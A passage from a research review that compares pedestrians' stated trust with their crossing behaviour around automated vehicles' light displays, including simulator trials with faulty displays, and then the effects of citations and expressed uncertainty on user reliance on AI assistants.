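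One plausible reason is that the light repeated what people already knew. They could see a line on the road where the vehicle would stop, and the pulsing band made them feel better about a decision they could make without it. They may also have been setting off about as early as the braking allowed, in which case a second display could not have made them start sooner. Either way, this is evidence about adding a light for people with smart glasses, and it doesn't show that a light band has no effect on behaviour when it is the only display.

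Wilbrink and Oehl also found that displays raised perceived safety whether or not the vehicles yielded. When neither vehicle yielded, average perceived safety was 4.45 with no display, 4.80 with the light band and 5.75 with both displays. The 2022 videos produced a similar result, but there the light pulsed on vehicles that kept going. In Wilbrink and Oehl's study, the band pulsed only when a vehicle was braking, and the projected path of a non-yielding vehicle ran on past the pedestrian. Someone who can see that a vehicle won't stop knows to wait, and may well feel safer as a result. Higher perceived safety near a non-yielding vehicle therefore doesn't by itself show overtrust, because the display may have been accurate.

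### Where each comparison belongs

Most displays that signalled yielding changed both ratings and behaviour. Only one comparison clearly shows ratings rising without a change in behaviour, and it involved a light band that people saw in addition to another display. In the other possible cases, the signals were mixed, the measures conflicted, or the differences were too uncertain to rule out a change in crossing.

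| Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 video study: pulsing light, whether or not the vehicle yielded | Trust and perceived safety rose | Willingness to cross rose | Both changed, for intention only |
| 2022 video study: steady light | Trust rose slightly | Willingness rose slightly, not reported as significant | Unclear |
| 2021 virtual-reality study: steady band | No significant change | No significant change | Neither changed |
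| 2021 virtual-reality study: informative band | Certainty rose | Decided sooner | Both changed |
| Lau and colleagues: pulsing light | Perceived safety rose | Crossed sooner | Both changed |
| Lau and colleagues: steady light | One safety rating fell | No significant change | Ratings only, but downwards |
| Colley and colleagues: light strip | Trust rose, perceived safety did not | Total time fell, time at the kerb did not | Depends on the measure |
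| Colley and colleagues: countdown | No significant change in trust or perceived safety | No significant change | Neither changed |
| Tran and colleagues: unlinked displays | Trust and perceived safety rose | Crossed sooner | Both changed |
| Tran and colleagues: linked displays | Perceived safety rose | No significant change on average | Ratings only, with mixed signals |
| Izquierdo and colleagues: gentle braking | Confidence rose | Crossed sooner | Both changed |
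| Izquierdo and colleagues: abrupt braking | Confidence rose | No earlier, but with less time to collision | Ratings only, if distance is the measure |
| Faas and colleagues, as Lau and colleagues describe them | Trust and perceived safety rose | Slightly sooner, not significant | Ratings only, but uncertain |
| Wilbrink and Oehl: light band alone | Perceived safety rose | Crossed sooner | Both changed |
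| Wilbrink and Oehl: light band added to augmented reality | Perceived safety rose | Almost identical | Ratings only |

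## Pedestrians who crossed sooner without saying they felt safer

No comparison so far clearly belongs in the bottom left cell of the grid, where behaviour changes and ratings stay the same. The best candidate comes from a simulator at the University of Leeds, where a light band led people to make some crossings more than half a second sooner without significantly changing how safe they said they felt.

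### A light band by day and by night

Lee, Madigan and colleagues, in *Crossing in the dark* (2026), studied 29 adults aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 in a simulator, a room nine metres long and four wide with a virtual street projected around it. Participants walked across the road instead of pressing a button. Two cars approached at 25 or 30 mph, three or five seconds apart, and people could cross between them if they felt comfortable.

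In half of the main trials, the second car braked from 30 metres away and stopped just short of the crossing path. In half of those, a cyan band around its windscreen and roof began to pulse when the car started braking. The researchers had told participants that the band meant "I am yielding". Each person did 32 of these trials in daylight and 32 at night, with streetlights and headlights on.

When the second car braked, everyone eventually crossed. Some people went almost as soon as the first car had passed, while others waited until the second had clearly slowed. Lee and colleagues analysed these early and late crossings separately, dividing them at the point where the second car had lost a third of its speed. They measured crossing initiation time from the moment the back of the first car passed the pedestrian. After each crossing, people rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that they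 had felt safe.

The light made no difference to the early crossings, which typically began within about half a second of the gap opening, usually before the light came on. Among people who waited for the car to brake, crossing initiation time averaged 6.38 seconds with the light and 6.96 without it (p < 0.001). The published estimates imply that people started about 0.4 seconds sooner with the light by day and 0.7 seconds sooner at night, so the light removed much of the extra time they otherwise took in the dark.

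Perceived safety in these late crossings rose by an estimated 0.11 points on the four-point scale, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.083). The margin of error allows for a true rise of about 0.2 points. A ceiling effect is a weaker explanation here than it was for the Jeep, because late crossers' ratings averaged 3.51 by day and 3.29 at night, which left some room to rise. The difference between day and night was significant, so the scale could detect fairly small changes in how safe people felt.

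Lee and colleagues conclude that the light did not make people more comfortable around automated vehicles, but the ratings can be read another way. Participants chose when to walk, and someone who always waits until crossing feels safe enough will give much the same rating each time. A light could reassure that person enough to cross sooner and barely change the rating. This can't fully explain the result, since people also chose when to walk in front of the van in Braunschweig, and there the pulsing light raised perceived safety as well. Still, an unchanged rating after an earlier crossing is weak evidence that the light reassured nobody. The experiment also didn't ask about trust, so it belongs in the bottom left cell only for perceived safety.

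The paper is inconsistent about which age group felt safer. In the results text and table, older people gave higher ratings than younger people in the trials where the car did not brake (an average of 3.72 against 2.46), but the discussion describes them as feeling less safe. The main result doesn't depend on which is right, because the light's effect on late crossings did not differ significantly between the age groups, in either crossing times or ratings.

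An earlier experiment in the same simulator produced a wider gap between behaviour and ratings. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, showed one group of 20 people a car that flashed its headlights when it yielded, and another group of 20 a car with the pulsing band. Nobody explained either signal to them. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although this goes against the Highway Code.

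| Signal on a yielding car | Change in crossing initiation time | Perceived safety without signal (out of 4) | Perceived safety with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing headlights | 1.10 s sooner | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Pulsing light band | 0.21 s sooner | 3.30 | 3.44 |

The headlights led pedestrians to cross more than a second sooner but barely raised ratings. The paper doesn't test that small rise on its own, but the spread of the ratings makes a true increase of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The band had a smaller effect on when pedestrians crossed, and its ratings rose slightly more, but the two signals did not differ significantly in their effect on ratings (p = 0.25).

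### What participants said had guided them

At the end of the 2026 experiment, people answered an open question about what information they had used to decide. They mentioned speed most often, followed by distance.

| Information named | Participants (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Speed | 33 |
| Distance | 24 |
| Gap between the cars | 17 |
| Whether the car stopped | 12 |
| The display | 5 |

When asked directly on the questionnaire whether the display had affected their crossing, 29 of the 46 said yes. The proportion who credited the light was 11% or 63%, depending on the question.

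Neither figure shows how many people relied on the light. The open question covered the whole experiment, and the light appeared in only 18 of each person's 66 trials, so even someone who used the light whenever it came on could naturally have answered with speed and distance. The direct question has the opposite problem. It suggests an answer, so someone who had barely thought about the light might decide that it must have had some effect.

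The crossing times show that the light affected late crossings on average, but not which pedestrians it affected. Comparing each person's answer with their own crossing times, with and without the light, could test whether people knew they had relied on it, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison. Without it, the results suggest only that people can act on a signal and not think to mention it. About the same share of people named the light at Leeds as said they had used the van's display at Duke, where the display had no significant effect.

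Participants' explanations of the light were also a poor guide to how it affected them. Younger participants tended to give it a definite meaning, most often that the car would stop. Older participants gave vaguer answers, such as "Blue light gives information". Yet the estimated time saved was almost the same in both age groups.

Of the 17 people who said the light had not affected them, six said they did not trust it and six said they had used the car's movement or other information. Of the 29 who said it had affected them, five mentioned feeling safer or more confident. One older participant in this group was unsure what would happen if the light came on and the car did not stop.

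### Two trials with an inaccurate light

The daytime and night-time blocks each ended with a failure trial. In these trials, the second car approached at 30 mph, three seconds behind the first, with its band pulsing, and did not slow down.

The inaccurate light had no significant effect on whether people crossed (p = 0.328). Each person had only two such trials, so the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of crossing to odds almost five times higher. The paper still concludes that the display increased the percentage of crossings in front of cars that were not slowing. That claim is too strong for this result, which also doesn't show that the light was harmless.

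The abstract adds that the failure trials mainly affected younger people, which seems to be based on collisions. Younger participants had one collision in 58 trials with the inaccurate light (1.72%) and four without a light, which the paper gives as 0.43%. That percentage divides the four collisions by all 928 trials in which the car did not brake, including those with slower cars and longer gaps. But all four happened at 30 mph with a three-second gap, the same conditions as in the failure trials. There were 232 such trials without a light, so the comparable rate is also 1.72%, and the apparent increase comes entirely from the choice of denominator. Inaccurate signals can still be dangerous, and pedestrians ran a much higher risk in an earlier simulator experiment, *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*.

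### Ratings that rose only after a few encounters

A rating that doesn't rise in one session may still rise later. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked ratings from one encounter to the next. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets encountered a car with a thin strip of light at the bottom of its windscreen. When the car yielded, a bright segment of the strip moved towards the side where the pedestrian stood. Half of them first watched a video of about three minutes that explained the light, and the other half received no explanation.

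Each participant met the car eight times in each of four conditions: yielding or driving past, with or without the display. They pressed a button when they believed the car was yielding to them, and the time of that press served as the crossing initiation time. After each trial they rated perceived safety and trust from 1 to 7.

With the display, untrained people pressed the button 0.48 seconds sooner and trained people 1.35 seconds sooner. Pressing a button is less of a commitment than stepping into a road. The instructions also made the press partly a test of whether people understood the signal, so it isn't surprising that the display had a larger effect on those who had just learned what the signal meant.

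The trend in ratings differed between the two groups. The table gives the display's estimated effect at the first and last encounters, calculated from the coefficients of the published statistical models.

| Effect of the display (points on a 7-point scale) | First encounter | Eighth encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, trained | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Perceived safety, untrained | −0.1 | +1.4 |
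| Trust, trained | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Trust, untrained | 0.0 | +1.7 |

Trained people felt safer and more trusting from the start. For untrained people, the display's effect was not significant in the first two encounters, became significant at the third and kept growing. The third encounter is not a natural turning point, because the effect was modelled as changing by the same amount each time, and a larger sample might have made it significant earlier.

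The analysis doesn't establish whether untrained people acted on the light before they felt reassured by it. The paper's discussion suggests they did, remarking that crossing behaviour changed relatively quickly. But the model for crossing times has no term that lets the display's effect vary from one encounter to the next, so the 0.48 seconds is an average over all eight. Untrained people may have pressed the button sooner from the first encounter, or the difference may have started at zero and grown along with their ratings. Averaged over the session, both ratings and behaviour changed, which would put the display in the top left cell. After only two encounters, the ratings had not changed significantly.

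Behaviour can be slow to change too. In the 2022 Leeds experiment, where participants didn't know what the signals meant, flashing headlights affected crossing times within the first block of trials. The unfamiliar light band did so only after participants had completed a block with 12 examples of it, according to Lee and colleagues.

### Changes over several days

Very few experiments bring people back for another session. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022) reports three sessions over five days with 21 people in Darmstadt. The analysis covers 17 of them, because three discovered that the car had a hidden driver and one dropped out. The car approached at 20 km/h and either drove past or braked from 22.2 metres. Seven people saw a light that showed only that the car was automated, and ten saw one that also showed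 that the car had detected them and, when it braked, that it would yield.

Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The score was the share of the car's approach from 40 metres to 2 metres away during which the button was down.

| Yielding vehicle | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, status light only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Automated, status, detection and intention | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
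| Ordinary car with a visible driver | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Joisten and colleagues report that people became more willing to cross close to the yielding car as they gained experience, especially with the fuller display. By the third session, people with that display held the button down on every trial once the car was within 10 metres, while some with the status light still let go at around 5 metres.

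This pattern comes from graphs, and the researchers did not test it statistically. The overall score for the automated car did not rise significantly (p = 0.087), and it rose less with the fuller display than with the status light. The score rose most clearly for the ordinary car, which had no display, so much of what people learned may have been how the test car braked or how to do the task. The experiment did not include an automated car without a light, and its only measure falls between a rating and an actual crossing. It supports the idea that one session can miss later changes, but it can't show whether feelings or actions change first.

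*Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on that point. In the study, 24 people in Germany crossed a virtual street on three days within a week, each day with and without a pulsing light band on the automated cars. The band raised trust from 3.98 to 4.27 out of 5 and perceived safety from 1.97 to 2.21 on a scale from −3 to 3. Neither effect changed significantly from day to day.

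Over the three days, waiting times at the kerb rose when the cars had the band and fell when they had none (p = 0.009 for the difference in trend). People also increasingly said that the cars' signals had influenced them. Perhaps they learned to wait for the light. On average they took 20.28 seconds to get across with the band and 18.50 without it, a delay not reported in the abstract. The individual figures are rough because each person made only one crossing per condition per day, but an experiment that ended on the first day would have shown a different effect of the band on behaviour and much the same effect on trust.

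Repeated exposure can make people more careful within a single session as well. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, used signals that came on whenever a car slowed, even if it was slowing for a traffic light further on. In trials where the car yielded, people appeared to wait longer as the session went on when there was a signal, while without one they waited less. The researchers collected no ratings of trust or safety, so we don't know whether people also came to trust the signals less.

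Better understanding might explain some of these changes, but the evidence is mixed. In the German virtual-reality experiment, people rated the cars as easier to understand on the third day than on the first. *Pedestrians' Mental Model Development after Initial Encounters with Automated Driving Systems* (2022) reports no such change among 37 people who met an automated vehicle 60 times over three days.

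So ratings and behaviour can change at different times, and a single session may miss a later change in either. This weakens some null results from outdoor trials. In Orbassano, each person made only three crossing decisions with each of the Jeep's two unexplained lights. Untrained people in the directional-light experiment needed about three encounters before their ratings rose detectably, and the unexplained band at Leeds affected crossing times only after a dozen encounters. The Jeep's lights might have changed ratings, crossing decisions or both if the trial had lasted longer.

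## What pedestrians did when the display was wrong

In most of the trials described so far, the display was accurate, so pedestrians would have crossed safely whether they followed the light or ignored it and watched the car slow down. In *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) let people at the Leeds simulator get used to an accurate light, then switched it on in a car that kept driving. More than a third of the participants were on the road when the car passed.

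### A light that was accurate 18 times before it failed

Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each did 50 trials at the edge of a single-lane road. In every trial a car came round a corner at 30 mph, and the person walked across or waited. The trials came in blocks of 12. In each block the car yielded eight times and drove past four times. A white band of light pulsed around its roof and grille in six of the eight trials where it yielded, and never when it drove past.

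After three blocks, and 18 accurate signals, came the first failure trial. A fourth ordinary block followed, and then a second failure trial.

The light normally came on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. The researchers expected the early light to teach people to start crossing before the car had slowed, which would leave them more exposed when the light was wrong.

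After each trial, people rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the situation was risky, that they could understand the car, and that they trusted its behaviour and appearance. Motion trackers recorded where they walked. The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, leaving 28 who saw the early light and 25 who saw the late one.

In the ordinary trials, both lights raised trust and led people to enter the road sooner, so the experiment belongs in the top left cell of the grid. *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives averages for 54 people because it excluded six instead of seven. The table combines results for the two braking distances, and "before" means the third block and "after" the fourth. The walking distances show how far people had gone 7.5 seconds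 into the trial. The near edge of the road was 2.05 metres from their starting point and the far edge was 6.24 metres from it.

| | Trust, early light | Trust, late light | Distance walked, early light | Distance walked, late light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields, light off, before | 5.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |
| Car yields, light on, before | 8.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 m | 3.0 m |
| First failure trial | 1.6 | 2.4 | – | – |
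| Car yields, light on, after | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 m | 2.7 m |
| Second failure trial | 1.7 | 2.1 | – | – |

Without the light, the average person had only just left the kerb at 7.5 seconds. With the early light they were halfway across.

In the first failure trial, 19 of the 53 people (36%) were on the road when the car passed. In the twelve earlier trials where the car drove past with its light off, only four of them had ever been on the road as it passed. The car drove the same way in both kinds of trial, so the light is the obvious explanation for the difference.

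Almost everyone walked to the edge of the road and stopped. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, and some people set off at once. At 30 mph a car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, slightly less time than it takes to walk across 4.19 metres of road at an ordinary pace. Some people noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back.

The 36% figure leaves out anyone who set off and got back to the pavement in time, so it isn't quite the share who acted on the light. It isn't the share who were hit either, because the car was less than half as wide as the road and could pass someone standing just off the kerb. But some people were more than a metre into the road, and the paper counts those cases as collisions.

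The timing of the light in earlier trials made no difference to how people responded to the first failure. When the light came on in a car that was not braking, ten of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road, as were nine of the 25 in the late-light group. The late-light result is surprising because that group had only ever seen the light come on after the car had started braking, so they could have learned to treat it as confirmation of what they had already seen for themselves.

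### The second failure, and how trust recovered

In the second failure trial, none of the 28 people with the early light were on the road, compared with five of the 25 with the late light. The researchers had predicted the opposite. According to the thesis, all five had also been on the road the first time.

The paper suggests that people with the early light learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. They had time to do this and still benefit from the signal, whereas a late light left little time for checking. The evidence is mixed. Both groups entered the road later after the first failure, though the change was larger in the early group. The difference between five and zero also rests on very few people. It is significant at the paper's threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.019), but the thesis used a threshold of 0.01 and treats almost the same result (p = 0.021) as no difference.

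Trust ratings fell sharply in both failure trials. After the first, they rose again in the next ordinary trial. Participants were rating the vehicle they had just met, so it made sense to give a low rating to a car that nearly ran them over and a higher one to a car that lit up and stopped. The rise therefore does not show that they forgot a near miss within a minute.

The ratings from ordinary trials after the failure matter more. With the early light, trust fell significantly, by about 1.2 points from its earlier level. With the late light, it fell by about half a point, which was not quite significant (p = 0.057), and perceived risk didn't change significantly either. But people in the late group entered the road significantly later than before (p = 0.004), so the failure had made them more cautious than their ratings alone would suggest.

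Participants' accounts of their own decisions would also have been misleading. At the end, they rated from 1 to 5 how important each cue had been in deciding whether it was safe to cross. Speed averaged 4.72, braking 4.50, distance 4.14 and the light 4.05. The light came last, though it had led a third of them into the path of a car whose speed hadn't changed. They gave these ratings after seeing the light fail twice, which may have made them less willing to call it important.

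### Why the share might differ on a street

Before the experiment, participants signed a form explaining that the car was yielding when the light was on, and might or might not yield when it was off. Nobody told them that the light could be wrong. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood a car's intention more easily once someone had explained its display, so the form probably strengthened the effect of the light.

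The paper uses the word "misuse" for walking into the road without critically evaluating the signal. But the experimenters had given these pedestrians a rule, and the pedestrians had then seen it hold 18 times in a row, so relying on it was a reasonable inference from what they knew. The experiment shows that they relied on the light enough to be hit by a car, but it is less clear whether they should have known better.

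The experiment's design also made people more likely to rely on the light. Some people in pilot tests hadn't noticed it, so the researchers made it brighter, since they wanted to study what happens when people see it. On a sunny street with several cars and no instructions, many pedestrians might miss such a light. In the later Leeds experiment by Lee and colleagues, people had seen fewer accurate signals before the first failure, and an inaccurate light had no significant effect on whether they crossed.

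The exclusions have a limited effect on the results. The seven excluded people had been on the road, or already across it, in at least seven of the 18 trials where the car didn't yield. If all seven had been on the road in the first failure trial, the share for the full sample would be 43%, and if none had, 32%. The paper also reports that the statistical results were generally the same with everyone included.

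One of the excluded participants was a man who crossed early in every trial. According to the thesis, he explained that he always expects an automated vehicle to stop for him in real life, and that he expected the same in the simulator. The researchers considered his behaviour careless and unrealistic, but he may have been the clearest case of overtrust in the study, although his trust was in the vehicle and did not depend on the light.

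People may have been bolder because nobody could be hurt in the simulator, but that doesn't easily explain why the same people were careful when the car's light was off and much less careful when it was on. If they had thought of the car as a harmless picture, they would presumably have walked in front of it more often with the light off too. They also rated the failure trials between 7.8 and 8.9 out of 10 for risk.

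A real display can also cause this problem when it is working correctly. A car might signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is meant for them. The paper suggests teaching people that a display may be meant for someone else. It also says automatic emergency braking could prevent some of the collisions, depending on how early the car detects that someone is stepping out.

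### Two smaller experiments with faulty displays

The first experiment on this question seemed to reach a different result. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, put 18 people in a virtual street where a waste container blocked the pavement and a banknote lay in the middle of the road. An approaching car displayed either a green walking figure, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. Each person did 12 trials. For nine of the 18 people, the display was wrong in the ninth trial.

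This experiment recorded both behaviour and ratings. In all 207 trials with an accurate display, people crossed when they saw the green figure and waited when they saw the hand. In the nine trials with a wrong display, nobody crossed.

In those nine trials, the display was wrong in two ways. Some people saw a green figure on a car that drove on, and avoided a collision by staying on the pavement. Others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and waited unnecessarily. The second group relied on the display, and told the experimenter that they hadn't crossed because of the hand. The first group seems to have given more weight to the car's movement than to the signal to cross. It would make sense for people to want more evidence before stepping into a road than before staying out of it.

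But the two errors alternated between participants, so only four or five people saw the dangerous one. If each had the 36% chance of being on the road found at Leeds, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them would be on it. Holländer and colleagues' findings therefore don't contradict the Leeds result or demonstrate dangerous overreliance, despite the paper's title.

Pedestrians' ratings of perceived safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. The paper supports this with tests comparing the two groups over the whole session, and concludes that a single malfunction severely influences perceived safety and confidence. But the group that saw the malfunction gave higher average ratings than the other group, at 4.31 out of 5 against 3.88 for safety and 4.44 against 4.13 for trust. The tests also treat each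 person's 12 ratings as if they came from 12 people. The paper's graph shows the drop in the ninth trial, but those tests can't be evidence for it.

Only two participants said at the end that the car had not behaved as expected, although nine had seen it contradict its display. The researchers take this as a sign that people are poor at monitoring automation. However, the sudden drop in ratings suggests that participants did notice at the time. When asked afterwards about the car in general, they may have given an answer that fitted the other 11 trials.

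*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) examined repeated malfunctions in two age groups. Nineteen people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined crossing an empty parking space. The car either drove straight past or began to turn into the space. A steady light in the windscreen meant that the car was automated, and a sweeping light meant that it would let the pedestrian cross.

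Participants pressed a key when they would no longer have crossed, but the paper reports only ratings, not those key presses. Average trust was 4.75 out of 7 after an introduction to the lights, 5.32 after a block of 18 accurate trials, and 4.04 after a second block in which the lights were wrong in six of the 18 trials. Feeling of safety fell from 5.69 to 4.22 between the two blocks.

Older people reported more trust throughout, with an average of 5.17 against 4.29 for younger people. The malfunctions lowered trust in both groups, with no detectable difference in the size of the drop, but they lowered older people's ratings of the light's usefulness significantly less. Hensch and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards overreliance among older people. Ratings alone can't establish that, because a person of 70 who gives a faulty light a higher score than a person of 30 does might still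 wait longer at the kerb.

Unlike the malfunction at Leeds, neither error tested whether people would follow a false invitation into the path of a car. When the light wrongly invited people to cross, the car drove straight on and never entered the parking space. In the other error, the car turned into the space with only its steady status light showing.

### What people infer when a display stays off

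A display can also affect pedestrians when it stays off. Once people know that a car's display lights up when the car is going to yield, a dark display suggests that the car won't.

Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025), at the Technical University of Dresden, tested this in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* They showed participants videos of a car with one of two displays, one meaning "I am braking" and the other "I intend to yield to you". Participants indicated when they would start to cross and repeatedly rated their trust.

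Both displays conveyed yielding when they came on and drew attention to a failure to yield when they stayed off. The braking display misled people more easily, because a car can brake without intending to let anyone cross. Its message was accurate every time, but participants repeatedly took it as a promise to yield. They rated the user experience no worse for the braking display, so the ratings did not reveal the problem.

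After the car failed to yield, trust fell sharply. Crossing decisions recovered quickly, but trust took longer. The reverse happened in the late-light group at Leeds, where people crossed more cautiously after a failure even though their trust had nearly recovered. The experiments differ too much for us to explain the contrast, but together they show that neither measure always follows the other.

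If people read meaning into a dark display, a car with its light off isn't a neutral point of comparison. At Leeds, people used to the early light gave yielding cars with no light an average trust rating of 5.5, while people used to the late light gave them 6.3. Nobody tested that difference, and the two groups contained different people. Still, people in such experiments may mark down the dark car, which would make the gain in trust from adding a light look larger than it is. Lau and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the low rating of the steady band in Braunschweig.

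The effect may extend to cars without a display. In *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023), another video experiment, researchers varied the share of cars with a front brake light. The share affected how willing people were to cross in front of cars without the light, whether or not those cars yielded. Whether a larger share made people more or less willing to cross depended on how far away the car was.

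### Why accurate trials can hide overtrust

In 71% of the virtual-reality experiments that *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) examined, the car might either yield or drive on. This uncertainty makes people pay attention, but if the display is accurate in both cases, they act the same way whether they attend to the display or to the car. For example, in Holländer and colleagues' 207 accurate trials, people did what the display indicated every time, and they would have done the same if they had never looked at it.

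The problem is worse when a display reassures people without changing when they cross. The light band that Wilbrink and Oehl added to an augmented-reality display made people feel safer but left their crossing times almost identical. One pedestrian might have watched the vehicles as carefully as before, while another might have started watching the light instead. Both would report feeling safer and set off at the same moment, because the light and the braking came together, but the second would be in danger if the light were wrong. Crossing times from trials where the light was accurate can't distinguish these two pedestrians, so an unchanged crossing time isn't evidence that the reassurance was harmless.

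Earlier crossing is also ambiguous, because people who responded to the light may still have been watching the car. At Leeds, the light made people enter the road sooner on average, yet nearly two-thirds of them were still off the road when the light failed. An experiment without failure trials would have found the earlier crossing but not distinguished people who checked the car from those who didn't or who checked too late.

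In a failure trial, the display and the car's movement disagree, so people's behaviour shows which one they were relying on. Researchers need to compare the results with trials in which the same car drives past without a signal, because some people walk in front of cars anyway. It is also useful to test the opposite error, in which the car stops but shows no signal or shows a signal to wait. This can identify people who rely on the display so much that they don't cross even though the car has stopped.

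Researchers can't safely run failure trials with a real car, so the evidence will keep coming from simulators and videos. These trials can detect reliance on a faulty signal, but they can't establish how often real displays will be wrong, or whether someone's trust is miscalibrated when the risk stays hidden until a display fails. People also learn from the first failure, as the early-light group did, so each person provides only one clean observation. With 53 people, the 36% found at Leeds has a confidence interval of roughly 24% to 49%. Many of the experiments on light bands had fewer than 45 participants, too few to measure such a share precisely even if they had included a failure trial.

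## Citations, disclaimers and expressed uncertainty in AI assistants' answers

Experiments on AI assistants often test what people do when the system is wrong, because showing someone a wrong answer is much safer than running a failure trial with a real car. In two of the main experiments below, half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so we can see how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

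Citations, disclaimers and phrases such as "I'm not sure" work much like a vehicle's display. They accompany an answer and suggest how far to rely on it. The answer itself is like the car's movement, because users can examine it directly by looking for contradictions, comparing it with what they know or searching the web. Unlike a light band, a citation also gives users a way to check. It might increase reliance by making an answer look well supported, or reduce it by leading users to a page that contradicts the answer.

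These experiments usually measure reliance by agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the assistant's. This measure is imperfect because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own, but it does record a decision. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, instead use "reliance" to name one part of a questionnaire, so their measure of reliance is another form of stated trust.

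### Citations and stated trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some people saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it.

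Some participants saw relevant web addresses, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were not the sources GPT-4 had used to write the answer.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

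According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the results support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, which leaves a rise of about 0.13 for random citations. The paper doesn't test that rise, and the group sizes imply a standard error of roughly 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

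The 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations is also puzzling, because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For the other 90%, they never saw where the citations led, so any immediate effect on trust must have come from the numeral itself. The few answers they checked can't easily account for a gap that large across all the answers. Part of it may reflect differences between the two groups of people.

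Ding and colleagues call hovering over a citation "checking" it, but hovering showed only a web address, and they don't report whether anyone opened a page. People who hovered tended to give lower trust ratings. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked citations, but the distrust may have come first, since people who doubt an answer have more reason to look at its source. Ratings didn't change significantly on the questions that followed a check, even when the citation was random.

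The experiment didn't measure reliance. Nobody had to accept an answer or act on it, so the result belongs in the top row of the grid, but we don't know in which column. The researchers also didn't score the answers as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the extra trust made people better or worse calibrated.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both ratings and behaviour. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

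One of the four groups saw plain answers. In the second, half of the answers opened with first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half opened with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but". The fourth group had no assistant. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the wording did not indicate which ones were wrong.

| Measure | Plain answers | First-person uncertainty | Impersonal uncertainty | No assistant |
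|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the assistant is trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use it (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Agreement with its answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person uncertainty significantly lowered confidence, willingness to use the assistant and agreement, and raised accuracy. Impersonal uncertainty had no significant effect on any of these compared with plain answers.

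The result's place in the grid depends on which rating we use. First-person uncertainty lowered both confidence in the answers and agreement with them, so by the confidence rating it changed both stated trust and behaviour. But belief in the assistant's trustworthiness, an average of six questions about qualities such as ability and integrity, stayed the same. By that rating, the result belongs in the bottom left cell, with the pedestrians at Leeds who crossed sooner without saying that they felt safer. The two ratings are compatible, because someone can doubt a particular answer and still think well of an assistant that admits it is unsure.

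An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures below for wrong answers are 100% minus the published accuracy, since a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers.

| Answers people saw | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (no assistant) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain answers throughout | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group: answers without the phrase | 92.2% | 56.4% |
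| First-person group: answers with it | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without the phrase | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group: answers with it | 83.1% | 52.0% |

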